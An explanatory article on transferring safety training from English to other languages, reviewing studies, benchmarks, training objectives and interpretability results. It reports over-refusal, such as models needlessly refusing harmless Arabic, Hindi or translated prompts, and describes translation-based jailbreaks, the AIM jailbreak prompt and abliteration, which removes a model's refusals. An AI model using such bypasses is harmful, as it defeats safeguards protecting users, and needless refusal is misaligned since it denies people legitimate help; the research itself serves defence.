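# Transferring safety training from English to other languages with cross-lingual alignment objectives

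## Why a model that refuses in English may comply in Swahili

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Late in training, developers teach it to refuse harmful requests, mostly with English examples. These refusals only partly carry over to other languages. A model that declines a request in English may give a usable answer in Swahili or Zulu, which have millions of speakers but little text on the web. Cross-lingual alignment objectives are training methods that try to close this gap by teaching the model to match its own English behaviour in other languages. English is the anchor, and the language whose safety the method should improve is the target language.

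### How a model learns to refuse

In the first stage of training, pretraining, developers have the model predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text, and they adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the true next token more probable. Most of a model's command of languages comes from this stage, and some languages have much more text available than others. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sorted languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most developers train on. They called a language high-resource if it made up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below that. Italian and Vietnamese are high-resource, Korean and Thai are medium-resource, and Swahili, Javanese and Bengali are low-resource,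 even though Bengali has some 285 million native speakers.

A pretrained model will continue almost any text, harmful requests included. Supervised fine-tuning makes an assistant of it: developers supply prompts with good answers, and training raises the probability of those answers. Preference optimization then works with pairs of answers to the same prompt. Suppose the prompt is "How do I get into my neighbour's flat without a key?" The preferred answer declines and suggests calling the neighbour or the landlord, while the dispreferred one explains how to force the lock. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older technique, trains a separate reward model on such pairs and then trains the language model to score well with it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and minimizes this loss:

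$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the dispreferred one. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability the model being trained assigns to an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for a frozen copy from before training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the refusal and halves that of the lock-forcing answer, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to 0.63. The formula has no term for language, but for most models the training pairs are usually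 in English.

Some methods compare whole probability distributions instead of single answers. At each step a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one such distribution, $p$, lies from another, $q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical. Suppose a model opens with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time after an English prompt, but uses each half the time after the Swahili version. The divergence is 0.51 with Swahili as $p$ and English as $q$, and 0.37 with the two swapped, so a method has to specify the order.

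The model computes those next-token probabilities with a stack of layers, a few dozen in the models that most researchers in this field use. Each layer takes in one vector per token, called the hidden state, and outputs a revised one. The last layer's vectors determine the probabilities. Prompts in any language produce hidden states, so researchers can check whether those for a harmful request in Thai are close to those for the same request in English.

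Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, compared models' hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts in 14 languages. The direction in which the two kinds of prompt differ was roughly parallel across languages, but outside English the models often failed to separate them. On this account, the mechanism for refusing exists in most languages, but non-English prompts trigger it less reliably. That fits Deng and colleagues' earlier explanation that a model gets its multilingual ability in pretraining, and the later safety training, which is mostly in English, does not regulate all of it.

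### The discovery in 2023

Two groups published the finding in October 2023. One of them, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to translate AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful English instructions. They gave the translations to OpenAI's GPT-4 and translated its answers back into English. GPT-4 complied with fewer than 1% of the instructions in English, 43% in Scots Gaelic and 53% in Zulu. An attacker who tried each of four low-resource languages would have succeeded on 79% of the instructions, compared with 11% for four high-resource languages. AIM, then the top-voted jailbreak prompt (text designed to bypass a model's safeguards) on a site that collected them, succeeded on 56%. Translation didn't require writing such a prompt, and it cost two cents per thousand characters.

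The attack worked much less well in some low-resource languages. In Hmong and Guarani, about two thirds of GPT-4's answers were unclear because it repeated itself, identified the language, or translated the request instead of acting on it. A model has to be fairly good at a language to give harmful answers in it. Yong and colleagues call the safety failure mismatched generalization, a term from earlier work on jailbreaks, meaning that a model's capabilities extend to inputs that its safety training does not cover.

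When a machine-translated prompt gets past a safeguard, the cause may be a garbled translation rather than the language itself. Deng and colleagues largely ruled this out by paying native speakers to translate the prompts for their benchmark, MultiJail. It contains 315 harmful prompts in English and nine other languages, three each from the high-, medium- and low-resource levels. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 0.6% of the English prompts, 4.3% of those in high-resource languages and 14.9% of those in low-resource languages. For GPT-4, the figures were 1.0%, 3.6% and 10.2%. Bengali had the highest rates, at 28% for ChatGPT and 13% for GPT-4.

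Adding the AIM jailbreak, in English, before each prompt raised ChatGPT's unsafe rate to 72% in English and to an average of 81% in the other nine languages, with no clear trend by resource level. The choice of language matters much less once a jailbreak has bypassed the English safeguard.

Later studies use both test sets. They call the translated version of AdvBench "AdvBench-X", and it now covers languages that Yong and colleagues did not try, including Swahili. XSafety, a third benchmark from the same month by Wenxuan Wang and colleagues, covers 14 kinds of safety problem in ten languages.

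### The size of the gap in 2026

Small open-weight models, which anyone can download and on which researchers test nearly all the transfer methods, still show gaps between languages as wide as those of 2023. When Wang and colleagues gave 572 translated harmful prompts to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, it complied with 1.9% in English and 83% in Yoruba. A language's resource level only roughly predicts how often the model complies. The same model complied with 25% of the prompts in Japanese, a high-resource language, and with 9% in Polish. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Alibaba's newer Qwen3-8B on MultiJail. The attack success rate, the share of harmful prompts that do not get a safe response, was 14% in Italian, 20% in Javanese and 95% in Swahili. Javanese and Swahili are both low-resource, so scarcity of text cannot be the whole explanation.

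Government testers found a milder gap in larger models. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint exercise by AI safety institutes and government offices from eight countries and the European Union. They tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, both released in 2024, in ten languages, and human annotators judged whether each answer was acceptable. Every language came within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili (Swahili), at least one of the two models gave acceptable answers to jailbreak prompts only about half the time. In Kiswahili the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points within a single category of harm, so safety in a given language also depends on the model. Each test was run once, with few annotators per language, and the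 testers call the results indicative.

For at least one frontier developer, plain harmful requests in widely spoken languages no longer show the gap. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, Anthropic broke its results down by language:

| Language | Harmless answers to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 99.11% | 0.37% |
| Arabic | 99.87% | 1.09% |
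| Chinese | 99.64% | 0.56% |
| French | 99.72% | 0.54% |
| Hindi | 99.78% | 1.06% |
| Korean | 99.72% | 0.82% |
| Russian | 99.61% | 0.35% |

English has the lowest score of the seven languages on harmful requests. The remaining difference is mostly in needless refusals, which Arabic and Hindi speakers met almost three times as often as English speakers. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an earlier model, was still slightly safer in English than in Korean on the same prompts, with 98.60% harmless answers in English and 97.09% in Korean.

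These figures are weak evidence about low-resource languages, because all seven languages tested have more text available than Swahili or Yoruba. Anthropic also describes the test as nearly saturated, and ran the harder version in English only. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, covers the same seven languages but gives only their average, so it doesn't show whether any one language did worse than the rest. On average, the model alone gave harmless answers 94.67% of the time, rising to 99.53% on claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. Most of the shortfall against the previous model came from questions about illegal drugs.

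### Tying other languages to the English anchor

The obvious remedy is to give each language its own safety data. Deng and colleagues automated this by having ChatGPT generate multilingual safety examples, then fine-tuning it on those examples. Its rate of unsafe responses fell by about 6 percentage points on plain prompts and 21 points on prompts with the jailbreak, but it also became somewhat less useful.

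Critics of this approach object to the quality and cost of its data. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *MPO* that machine translation into low-resource languages produces odd phrasing and errors, and that preference optimization is very sensitive to such noise. Qin and colleagues add that good answers in these languages are expensive and hard to produce, and the expense recurs with each new language.

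Anchoring on English replaces much of that data with a comparison. In outline, the methods minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}^{\text{en}}_{\text{safe}}(\theta) + \lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{(x^{\text{en}},\,x^{t})}\Big[D\big(B_\theta(x^{t}),\,B_{\text{ref}}(x^{\text{en}})\big)\Big]$$

The first term is an ordinary safety loss on English data, such as DPO. In the second, $x^{\text{en}}$ and $x^{t}$ are the same request in English and in the target language, $B$ is the aspect of behaviour the method compares, $D$ is a distance measure, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. If $\lambda$ is zero, only the English safety training remains, and it transfers to some languages but not others. The English behaviour usually comes from a frozen copy of the model, because otherwise training might reduce the distance by making the English behaviour worse.

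Few methods match the template exactly. Many start from a model that already refuses well in English and either drop the first term or replace it with something that preserves the model's English behavior. The main design choice is what to compare.

One candidate is the safety margin, which says how much more likely the model finds a safe answer than an unsafe one, per token. With $|y|$ for the length of an answer in tokens, it is

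$$m = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$$

Zhao and colleagues measured the margin between safe and unsafe answers, which is the difference in their average log-probability per token. They used 100 English safety questions from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, each with a safe and an unsafe answer, and machine translations of the same items. For Llama-3.1-8B, the English margin was 1.58, so an average token of the safe answer was nearly five times as probable as one of the unsafe answer. In Swahili, the margin was 0.05, so the safe answer's average token was about 5% more probable. Attacks succeeded 9% of the time in English and 57% of the time in Swahili.

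The two measures do not always move together. Qwen2.5-7B had a slightly larger margin in Swahili than in Bengali, yet attacks succeeded 98% of the time in Swahili and 69% in Bengali. Even so, the margin gives training a number to aim at. The method of Zhao and colleagues penalizes the squared difference between the target-language margin and the English one, and a further term holds the model's English hidden states in place. (For Qwen2.5, which is strong in both English and Chinese, they treat both as anchors.)

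Other methods compare output probabilities. Qin and colleagues use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher receives the harmful prompt in both languages, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in the target language. The student receives only the target-language prompt. The loss is the KL divergence from the student's next-token distribution to the teacher's, averaged over the tokens of an answer the model generates itself, so nobody has to supply answers in any language.

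A method can also penalize the distance between the hidden states that a prompt and its translation produce at a middle layer, so that the model represents the Swahili request much like the English one before it begins to answer.

The last option is to transfer the change in weights. Developers can subtract a model's weights before safety training from its weights afterwards, then add the difference, called a task vector, to a model adapted to another language. This fits the template only loosely, because no loss trains the model to align the two languages. The method relies on the same weight change having the same effect in both.

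Anchoring still requires translation. Zhao and colleagues translate 100 pairs of answers into each target language, and Qin and colleagues need translated prompts. But training depends less on the translated text. In DPO, noisy translated pairs alone determine what the model learns about the target language. With a margin penalty, the English margin sets how hard training should push the safe and unsafe answers apart.

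Using English as the anchor limits other languages to English's level of safety. In the government tests, English answers to privacy prompts were worse than those in the best other language by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other, so aligning every language with English would have made some of them less safe. A jailbreak that works on 72% of English prompts will also often work in Bengali if the Bengali safeguard is copied from the English one. Some harms are also local, and Vij and colleagues advise developers to train and test on material that originates in each language, because literal translations miss names, customs and laws. Their Canadian team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese, judged the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and found that some of the prompts no longer tested for misuse.

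## Measuring what English-only safety training already transfers

A cross-lingual objective is worth adding only if it beats the simpler baseline of English safety training alone ($\lambda = 0$ in the template above). In published experiments, this baseline ranges from nearly sufficient to nearly useless, depending on the language, the model and the behaviour developers want to change.

### Twelve European languages

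The most detailed measurement comes from Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*. They built RefusEU, a dataset of harmful requests in 12 European languages. They class six of these languages, including Polish and Latvian, as low-resource, though all six have far more web text than Swahili. Language models wrote the requests directly in each language, covering 14 categories of crime. Each request is paired with a refusal and a harmful answer for use in DPO. The dataset has 2,889 training pairs and 1,400 test requests per language.

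Most open models already refuse many such requests, which would hide the effect of new training. Krasnodębska and colleagues therefore started from Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters (weights) whose refusals other developers had removed. The removal technique, abliteration, finds the refusal direction, which is the difference between the average hidden states for harmful and for harmless prompts, and deletes it from the model's computation. The researchers then ran DPO on English alone, on all 12 languages in equal amounts, on the six high-resource languages, and on every language except English. These are the attack success rates, in percent, before training and after the English-only and 12-language runs:

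| Test language | 8B before | 8B, English only | 8B, all 12 | 70B before | 70B, English only | 70B, all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 81.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| German | 26.2 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 49.8 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
| Italian | 64.3 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 66.7 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| French | 49.7 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 55.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Spanish | 73.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 76.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Portuguese | 70.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 74.2 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
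| Polish | 79.0 | 2.0 | 5.8 | 88.9 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| Czech | 58.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 70.1 | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Slovak | 62.1 | 3.6 | 9.2 | 72.1 | 13.5 | 0.7 |
| Slovenian | 58.2 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 73.3 | 19.8 | 1.5 |
| Lithuanian | 41.9 | 3.4 | 6.9 | 50.4 | 8.2 | 0.3 |
| Latvian | 53.9 | 6.2 | 8.9 | 57.3 | 7.5 | 1.1 |
| Average | 59.4 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 67.9 | 5.1 | 0.5 |

Training on English pairs alone produced most of the reduction in compliance with harmful requests. It lowered the 8B model's compliance rate in Latvian to 6%, compared with 35% for Meta's released model. After training, the 70B model refused almost all harmful requests in English but still complied with a fifth of those in Slovenian.

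Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is insufficient and report that the balanced set gave the lowest rates for both models. Their numbers support this only at 70B. At 8B, the balanced set had the highest average of the four sets, and the set without English had the lowest, at 2.1%. The differences at 8B are small, and without repeated runs, the order may be due to chance.

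The 8B results also make English-only training look better than it is. After that training, the model answered in the language of the prompt only about half the time in the six lower-resource languages, and 23% of the time in Slovak. A refusal in the wrong language counts as safe even if the user can't read it. The model also got worse at ordinary tasks such as rephrasing a sentence. An AI judge scored its correctness on these tasks in the six languages at 1.1 out of 5, down from 2.1 before training. The 70B model nearly always answered in the right language. Its two worst languages were Slovenian and Slovak, and the 8B model usually answered prompts in those two in some other language. If that other language was mostly English, the 8B model's attack success rate may be low partly because it switched to the language in which it refuses best.

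### Does the amount of data explain the difference?

The balanced set has 34,668 pairs, 12 times as many as the English set, so its advantage at 70B could come from the extra data as well as the extra languages. At 8B, Krasnodębska and colleagues controlled for quantity by training a separate model on 2,889 pairs in each language. English was the best language to train on, with an average attack success rate of 2.5% across the 12 test languages. French came next at 3.5%, German reached 5.8%, and Latvian was worst at 20.8%. The model trained only on Latvian still complied with 35% of the English requests.

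In seven of the 11 other languages, English pairs worked better than the same number of pairs in the language itself. The rate for Polish was 2.0% with English training and 3.4% with Polish training. Language switching does not explain most of these cases, because in five of the seven the two models answered in the prompt's language about equally often. The quality of the pairs may be part of the reason. In a manual review, the answer meant to be harmful was harmful in 93% of the English pairs but only 63% of the Latvian and 57% of the German ones, which gave DPO less contrast to learn from in those two languages.

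The amount of data therefore explains little at 8B, where 12 times as much did not lower the average. Nobody ran the matched comparison at 70B. The 70B model took about 180 update steps on the English set and about 2,170 on the balanced one, going by the paper's training settings and assuming that each of the 24 processors handled different examples. Training on the set of six high-resource languages, which has six times as many pairs as the English set, reduced the average for the six lower-resource languages from 9.1% to 5.2%, although the set contains none of them. Adding those languages doubled the set and brought the average down to 0.8%. More data, or more variety, seems to have accounted for part of the reduction, and data in the target languages for most of the rest. A balanced set of 2,889 pairs, about 240 per language, would be a fairer comparison with English.

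*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) similarly found that training on high-resource languages alone did worse than training that included other languages. The shortfall was small in absolute terms, since Google's Gemma-2-9B still ended at 1.2% on AdvBench-X.

The starting model probably also helped the English-only training. Deleting one direction leaves the rest of Meta's safety training in the weights, so training on 2,889 English pairs may have restored refusals the model had already learned in several languages. English-only training might transfer less in a model with no earlier safety training.

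### Swahili at three model sizes

Results are much worse in languages with less text. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually*, ran DPO on 2,835 English pairs with Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, whose original refusals were intact. They tested on 180 prompts in ten languages and had GPT-4o judge the answers. Their measure is the safety rate, the share of answers judged safe, so higher is better. The table gives it in percent, before and after training, for English and the five low-resource languages:

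| Test language | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 91 → 99 | 94 → 98 | 93 → 99 |
| Bengali | 13 → 29 | 27 → 45 | 53 → 71 |
| Urdu | 7 → 38 | 18 → 33 | 34 → 51 |
| Pashto | 16 → 31 | 10 → 24 | 21 → 30 |
| Kurdish | 24 → 47 | 19 → 31 | 12 → 17 |
| Swahili | 17 → 41 | 7 → 18 | 6 → 7 |

The Swahili rate rose by 23 points in the smallest model and by 1 point, or two prompts out of 180, in the largest. After training, the standard deviation across all ten languages was 30 points at 1.5B, 34 at 3B and 35 at 7B. Bu and colleagues infer that transfer weakens as models get larger. They attribute this to small models handling all languages in a shared internal space, while larger ones have room to develop a separate space for each.

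Bengali does not fit this account. A useful number here is the share of a language's gap to English that the training closed:

$$g = \frac{S^{t}_{\text{after}} - S^{t}_{\text{before}}}{S^{\text{en}}_{\text{after}} - S^{t}_{\text{before}}}$$

$S$ is the safety rate, $t$ is the target language and "en" is English. As the model grows, $g$ falls from 29% to 12% to 1% for Swahili but rises from 19% to 26% to 37% for Bengali. If larger models separated all languages more, $g$ should have fallen for Bengali too.

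The claim about separate spaces rests on work such as *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (Lim, Aji and Cohn, 2025). They used the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's hidden state into token probabilities as if it came from the last layer. With multiple-choice questions in many languages, they checked whether the middle layers favoured the answer in the prompt's language or its English translation. Qwen2.5-3B and the two smaller Gemma 2 models favoured English, while Qwen2.5-7B and 32B and the largest Gemma 2 leaned towards the prompt's language. Qwen's change between 3B and 7B coincides with the near disappearance of Swahili transfer. But half of the Swahili gain had already disappeared by 3B, and Lim and colleagues, who did not test refusals, found that separation harmed transfer less in larger models.

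Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) has evidence for the reverse trend. Researchers asked models for the opposite of "small" in several languages and traced the computation. Larger models shared more circuitry between languages, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features (internal units that stand for concepts) that a smaller model did. The examples were in English, French and Chinese, all high-resource. Increasing model size may well bring languages closer together only if the model has learned them thoroughly, which would fit Bengali and Swahili moving in opposite directions.

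The amount of training text in a language is a more promising explanation than model size. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compares small models that were each trained on a single language. Their representations of the same sentences became more alike as the training text grew from 5 to 1,000 megabytes, and a Swahili model also aligned with the English one. Size explains little of the difference in Bu and colleagues' results, where Gemma-2-9B had a Swahili safety rate of 94% before any extra training and the similarly sized Qwen had a rate of 6%.

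That 6% probably also reflects many nonsensical answers. On MultiJail, where the judge could mark an answer as invalid, the same untrained Qwen model had an attack success rate of only 31% in Swahili. English-only DPO reduced the rate to 25% in Swahili and from 33% to 18% in Bengali. The judge for the 180 prompts couldn't mark answers as invalid and scored each one from 0 to 10. The two sets of prompts also differ, but a model that can barely write Swahili will score badly on that scale whether or not it would help anyone cause harm.

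Qwen's poor safety in Swahili isn't specific to English-only training either. When Qin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DPO on pairs in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali, the attack success rate in Swahili, a held-out language, stayed at 94.9%. But Bu and colleagues raised the 7B model's Swahili safety rate to 93% by adding a loss that makes the hidden states of parallel prompts similar, so that model could learn to respond safely to Swahili prompts.

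### An earlier success with toxic text

Two years before these studies, English-only training had looked much more promising. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, ran DPO on 24,576 English pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. They then gave the models the openings of toxic texts in 17 languages and sampled 25 short continuations of each. For mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 46.8% to 3.9%. For Llama 3 8B it fell from 64.2% to 20.1%, and the other 7B and 8B models also improved less than the small ones. Here too the effect was weaker in larger models, but Li and colleagues attribute this to the training technique, because they updated all the weights of the small models and under 2% of those of the large ones.

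One way English safety training transfers in mGPT is through neurons (single units within a layer) that affect several languages at once. Of the model's 196,608 neurons, 36 promoted toxic words in multiple languages, and DPO on English text made them less active in all 17 languages. Manually reducing the activity of these 36 neurons cut average toxicity from 0.175 to 0.032.

The improvement was smallest in languages that mGPT represents least like English. To measure this, Li and colleagues used sentence retrieval. They took 200 prompts in English and in another language, and checked how often the English sentence closest to a foreign one was its translation:

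$$\text{accuracy}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_j \,\text{sim}\big(h^{t}_i, h^{\text{en}}_j\big) = i\Big]$$

Here $h_i$ is the model's internal representation of sentence $i$, sim is a measure of similarity, and $N$ is 200. The result is averaged over all layers. This average had a correlation of 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity, so retrieval accounts for about half of the variation in that reduction between languages. Spanish, German and related languages scored highest on retrieval and had the largest reductions in toxicity, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech had the smallest reductions.

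The 2024 result is consistent with the poor Swahili figures, because Li and colleagues tested an easier task and no low-resource languages, which their toxicity classifier didn't support. To continue a text less offensively, a model only has to avoid certain words, and the same neurons produce those words in many languages. To refuse, it has to recognize from the prompt that a request is harmful, and Wang and colleagues found that this recognition is what weakens outside English. RefusEU tests refusal, but in languages that Llama knows fairly well and with a model that had once refused. Bu and colleagues test refusal in languages that Qwen hardly knows, and English-only training has the least effect in that case.

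### Reading a baseline table

Measuring transfer starts with checking whether training improved safety in English. In Bu and colleagues' experiment, Gemma-2-9B's English safety rate went from 95.6% to 95.0%, so there was no improvement to transfer, and its flat Kurdish rate (19% before, 17% after) is weak evidence about transfer. If English did improve, the useful comparisons are with each language's own starting point and with English after training. Averages hide too much of the variation between languages. The 70B Llama's 5.1% average combines rates ranging from almost zero in English to 20% in Slovenian.

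Small test sets need care. Thirteen safe answers out of 180, the 7B Qwen's Swahili result, are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 12%. A table should also give the share of invalid responses, the share in the prompt's language and the refusal rate on harmless requests, since a model can reach a low attack success rate by failing at any of these. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B is an example from Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*. It complied with 0.4% of harmful prompts translated into dozens of languages, but it refused 32% of similarly worded harmless ones. (The 32% is probably too high, because human reviewers agreed that a prompt was harmless only 65% of the time.)

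Developers can't decide from English scores alone whether to add cross-lingual training. In the same tests, Olmo-3.1-32B complied with none of the original English prompts but 13.7% of the translated ones, while Llama-3.3-70B complied with 13.0% of the English prompts and 5.3% of the translated ones. It would make little sense to use English as the anchor for that Llama model until its English refusals improve. Qwen3.5-27B complied with at most 0.5% of either set, so it needs no cross-lingual training for plain requests like these.

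If a gap remains, the easiest next step is to add English data or train longer, since a cross-lingual method that uses 12 times as many examples should be compared with a baseline given as much data or training. If the gap persists and the answers in the target language are fluent and harmful, a cross-lingual objective could help. If most of the answers are garbled, the model has to learn the language better first.

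## Checking that the model understands the target language well enough

A model can apply its English safety training to a Swahili prompt only if it represents the two languages similarly in some of its layers. In most multilingual models, the middle layers do this, at least for languages the model has learned well. Developers can test for this similarity before they train anything. They should also test whether the model can write a readable refusal in the target language, because some models recognize a harmful request but answer with nonsense.

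### Where languages converge inside a model

In early work on English-centric models such as Llama 2, Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to the middle layers and found that these layers predicted English tokens before later layers switched to the target language. Dumas and colleagues (2025) copied hidden states from one prompt into another and showed that a model's representation of a concept can be separated from its representation of the language. *LangFIR* (2026), a paper on controlling a model's output language, fits both findings into a three-stage account in which early layers process the input words, middle layers work with concepts, and late layers produce words in a particular language.

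These results left open whether the middle layers are shared only because English dominates the training text. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, tested this by training small models from scratch on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up anywhere from 90% to 20% of the text, and one more model saw no English at all. The researchers broke each layer's activity down into features and measured how evenly each feature was active across the languages:

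$$H(f) = -\frac{1}{\log L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} p_l(f)\,\log p_l(f)$$

Here $p_l(f)$ is the share of feature $f$'s activity that occurs in language $l$, and $L$ is 5. A feature scores 0 if it is active in only one language, 1 if it is equally active in all five, and 0.43 if it is equally active in French and German but inactive in the others. In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the output. This pattern appeared with every mixture, including the one without English, so shared middle layers do not depend on a dominant language. Models with only four layers did not show this pattern.

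The experiment is weak evidence about languages with as little text as Swahili. Even in the mixture with 90% English, each of the other languages made up 2.5% of the text, whereas a low-resource language makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl.

Researchers agree that late layers are language-specific, but their results for early layers depend on the measure. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found 540 language-specific features in Llama 3.2 1B, mostly in the middle to late layers. Features shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early to middle layers. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) also reports that language-specific information in Llama-3.1-8B is concentrated in the second half of the model.

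Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs? Everywhere*, argue that no layer is neutral between languages. They took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Spanish, Portuguese and French, and averaged the hidden states for each language to find its centre. In the first, middle and last layers of Llama 3.2 1B, at least 98% of sentences were closest to the centre of their own language.

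This does not rule out transfer. A hidden state can reveal the language of a sentence and still be close to the hidden state of its translation. The transfer of safety training depends on whether meaning or language has more influence on which prompts have similar hidden states.

### The semantic bottleneck

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LASA*, compare the two influences directly. They take the same set of requests in several languages and record the hidden states at each layer. They then group these hidden states in two ways: by language, with all the Swahili prompts together, and by query, with all the translations of one request together. The silhouette score, a standard measure from statistics, shows how well each grouping fits. For a hidden state $x$, it is

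$$s(x) = \frac{b(x) - a(x)}{\max\big(a(x),\, b(x)\big)}$$

where $a(x)$ is the average distance from $x$ to the other members of its own group, and $b(x)$ is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The score is close to 1 if $x$ is much closer to its own group, and negative if it is closer to another one. Averaging over all hidden states at layer $l$ gives one score for the grouping by query, $S^{\text{query}}_l$, and one for the grouping by language, $S^{\text{lang}}_l$. The semantic bottleneck is the layer where the first exceeds the second by the most:

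$$L^{s} = \arg\max_{l}\big(S^{\text{query}}_l - S^{\text{lang}}_l\big)$$

Take an invented model whose hidden states have only two coordinates, and give it two requests, one about forcing a lock and one about boiling an egg. At a middle layer, the lock request is at (0, 0) in English and (0, 1) in Swahili, and the egg request is at (4, 0) in English and (4, 1) in Swahili. In the grouping by query, the English lock request is 1 away from its translation and on average 4.06 away from the two egg requests, so it scores (4.06 − 1) / 4.06 = 0.75. In the grouping by language, it is 4 away from the other English request and on average 2.56 away from the Swahili ones, so it scores (2.56 − 4) / 4 = −0.36. The other three points have the same scores by symmetry. The table adds two more layers with different distances:

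| Layer | Distance between translations | Distance between requests | Score by query | Score by language | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 4 | 1 | −0.36 | 0.75 | −1.11 |
| Middle | 1 | 4 | 0.75 | −0.36 | 1.11 |
| Late | 2 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 |

The middle layer is the bottleneck. The English centre is at (2, 0) and the Swahili centre is at (2, 1), and each point is closer to its own language's centre, so Martins and Dunn's test would still identify the language of every point in that layer. Real models behave similarly. Yang and colleagues put the bottleneck of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 14, and according to *CLaS-Bench*, from layer 14 onwards a simple classifier can identify the prompt's language from that model's hidden states with over 99% accuracy.

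The bottleneck's position varies too much for developers to copy it from another model. It was at layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 29 of 64 in Qwen2.5-32B. Across seven models, it fell between 44% and 68% of the way through the model. Finding the bottleneck doesn't require expensive translations, since its location didn't change meaningfully when Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's translations with ones from Google Translate or NLLB, an open translation model.

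The published scores are averages over all the languages, so a score could be high even if one language is poorly aligned with the rest. Developers with a single target language can compute both scores from English and that language alone.

### From knowing Swahili to recognizing harm

A bottleneck shows that translations lie close together, but not that the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. To test that, Yang and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads hidden states, to label prompts at the bottleneck layer as harmful or harmless. The training prompts were in English, Chinese and Korean. They then measured its accuracy on Swahili prompts and compared this with the model's Swahili score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The results for the Qwen2.5 models followed a saturation curve:

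$$\text{Acc}_{\text{safety}} = c\,\big(1 - a\,e^{-b\,\text{Acc}_{\text{MMLU}}}\big)$$

The constant $c$ is the highest accuracy the probe can approach, $b$ sets how quickly it approaches $c$, and $a$ sets how far below $c$ the curve starts. With invented values of $c = 0.95$, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 5$, raising the MMLU score from 30% to 50% lifts the probe's accuracy from 76% to 88%, but going from 50% to 70% adds only 4 points. If the real curve has this shape, improving a model's Swahili raises the probe's accuracy most when the model knows little Swahili.

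The curve fits very closely, accounting for 98.8% of the variation in the probe's accuracy ($R^2$ = 0.988). But Yang and colleagues list only six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and a curve with three adjustable constants will fit six points fairly easily. The models also come from one family, in which the larger ones are better at nearly everything, so the curve can't separate knowledge of Swahili from general ability. Similar fits for Thai and for Qwen3 were looser, with an average $R^2$ of about 0.90. The curve is reasonable evidence that a model with very poor Swahili will miss harmful requests, but it doesn't give developers a minimum score to aim for.

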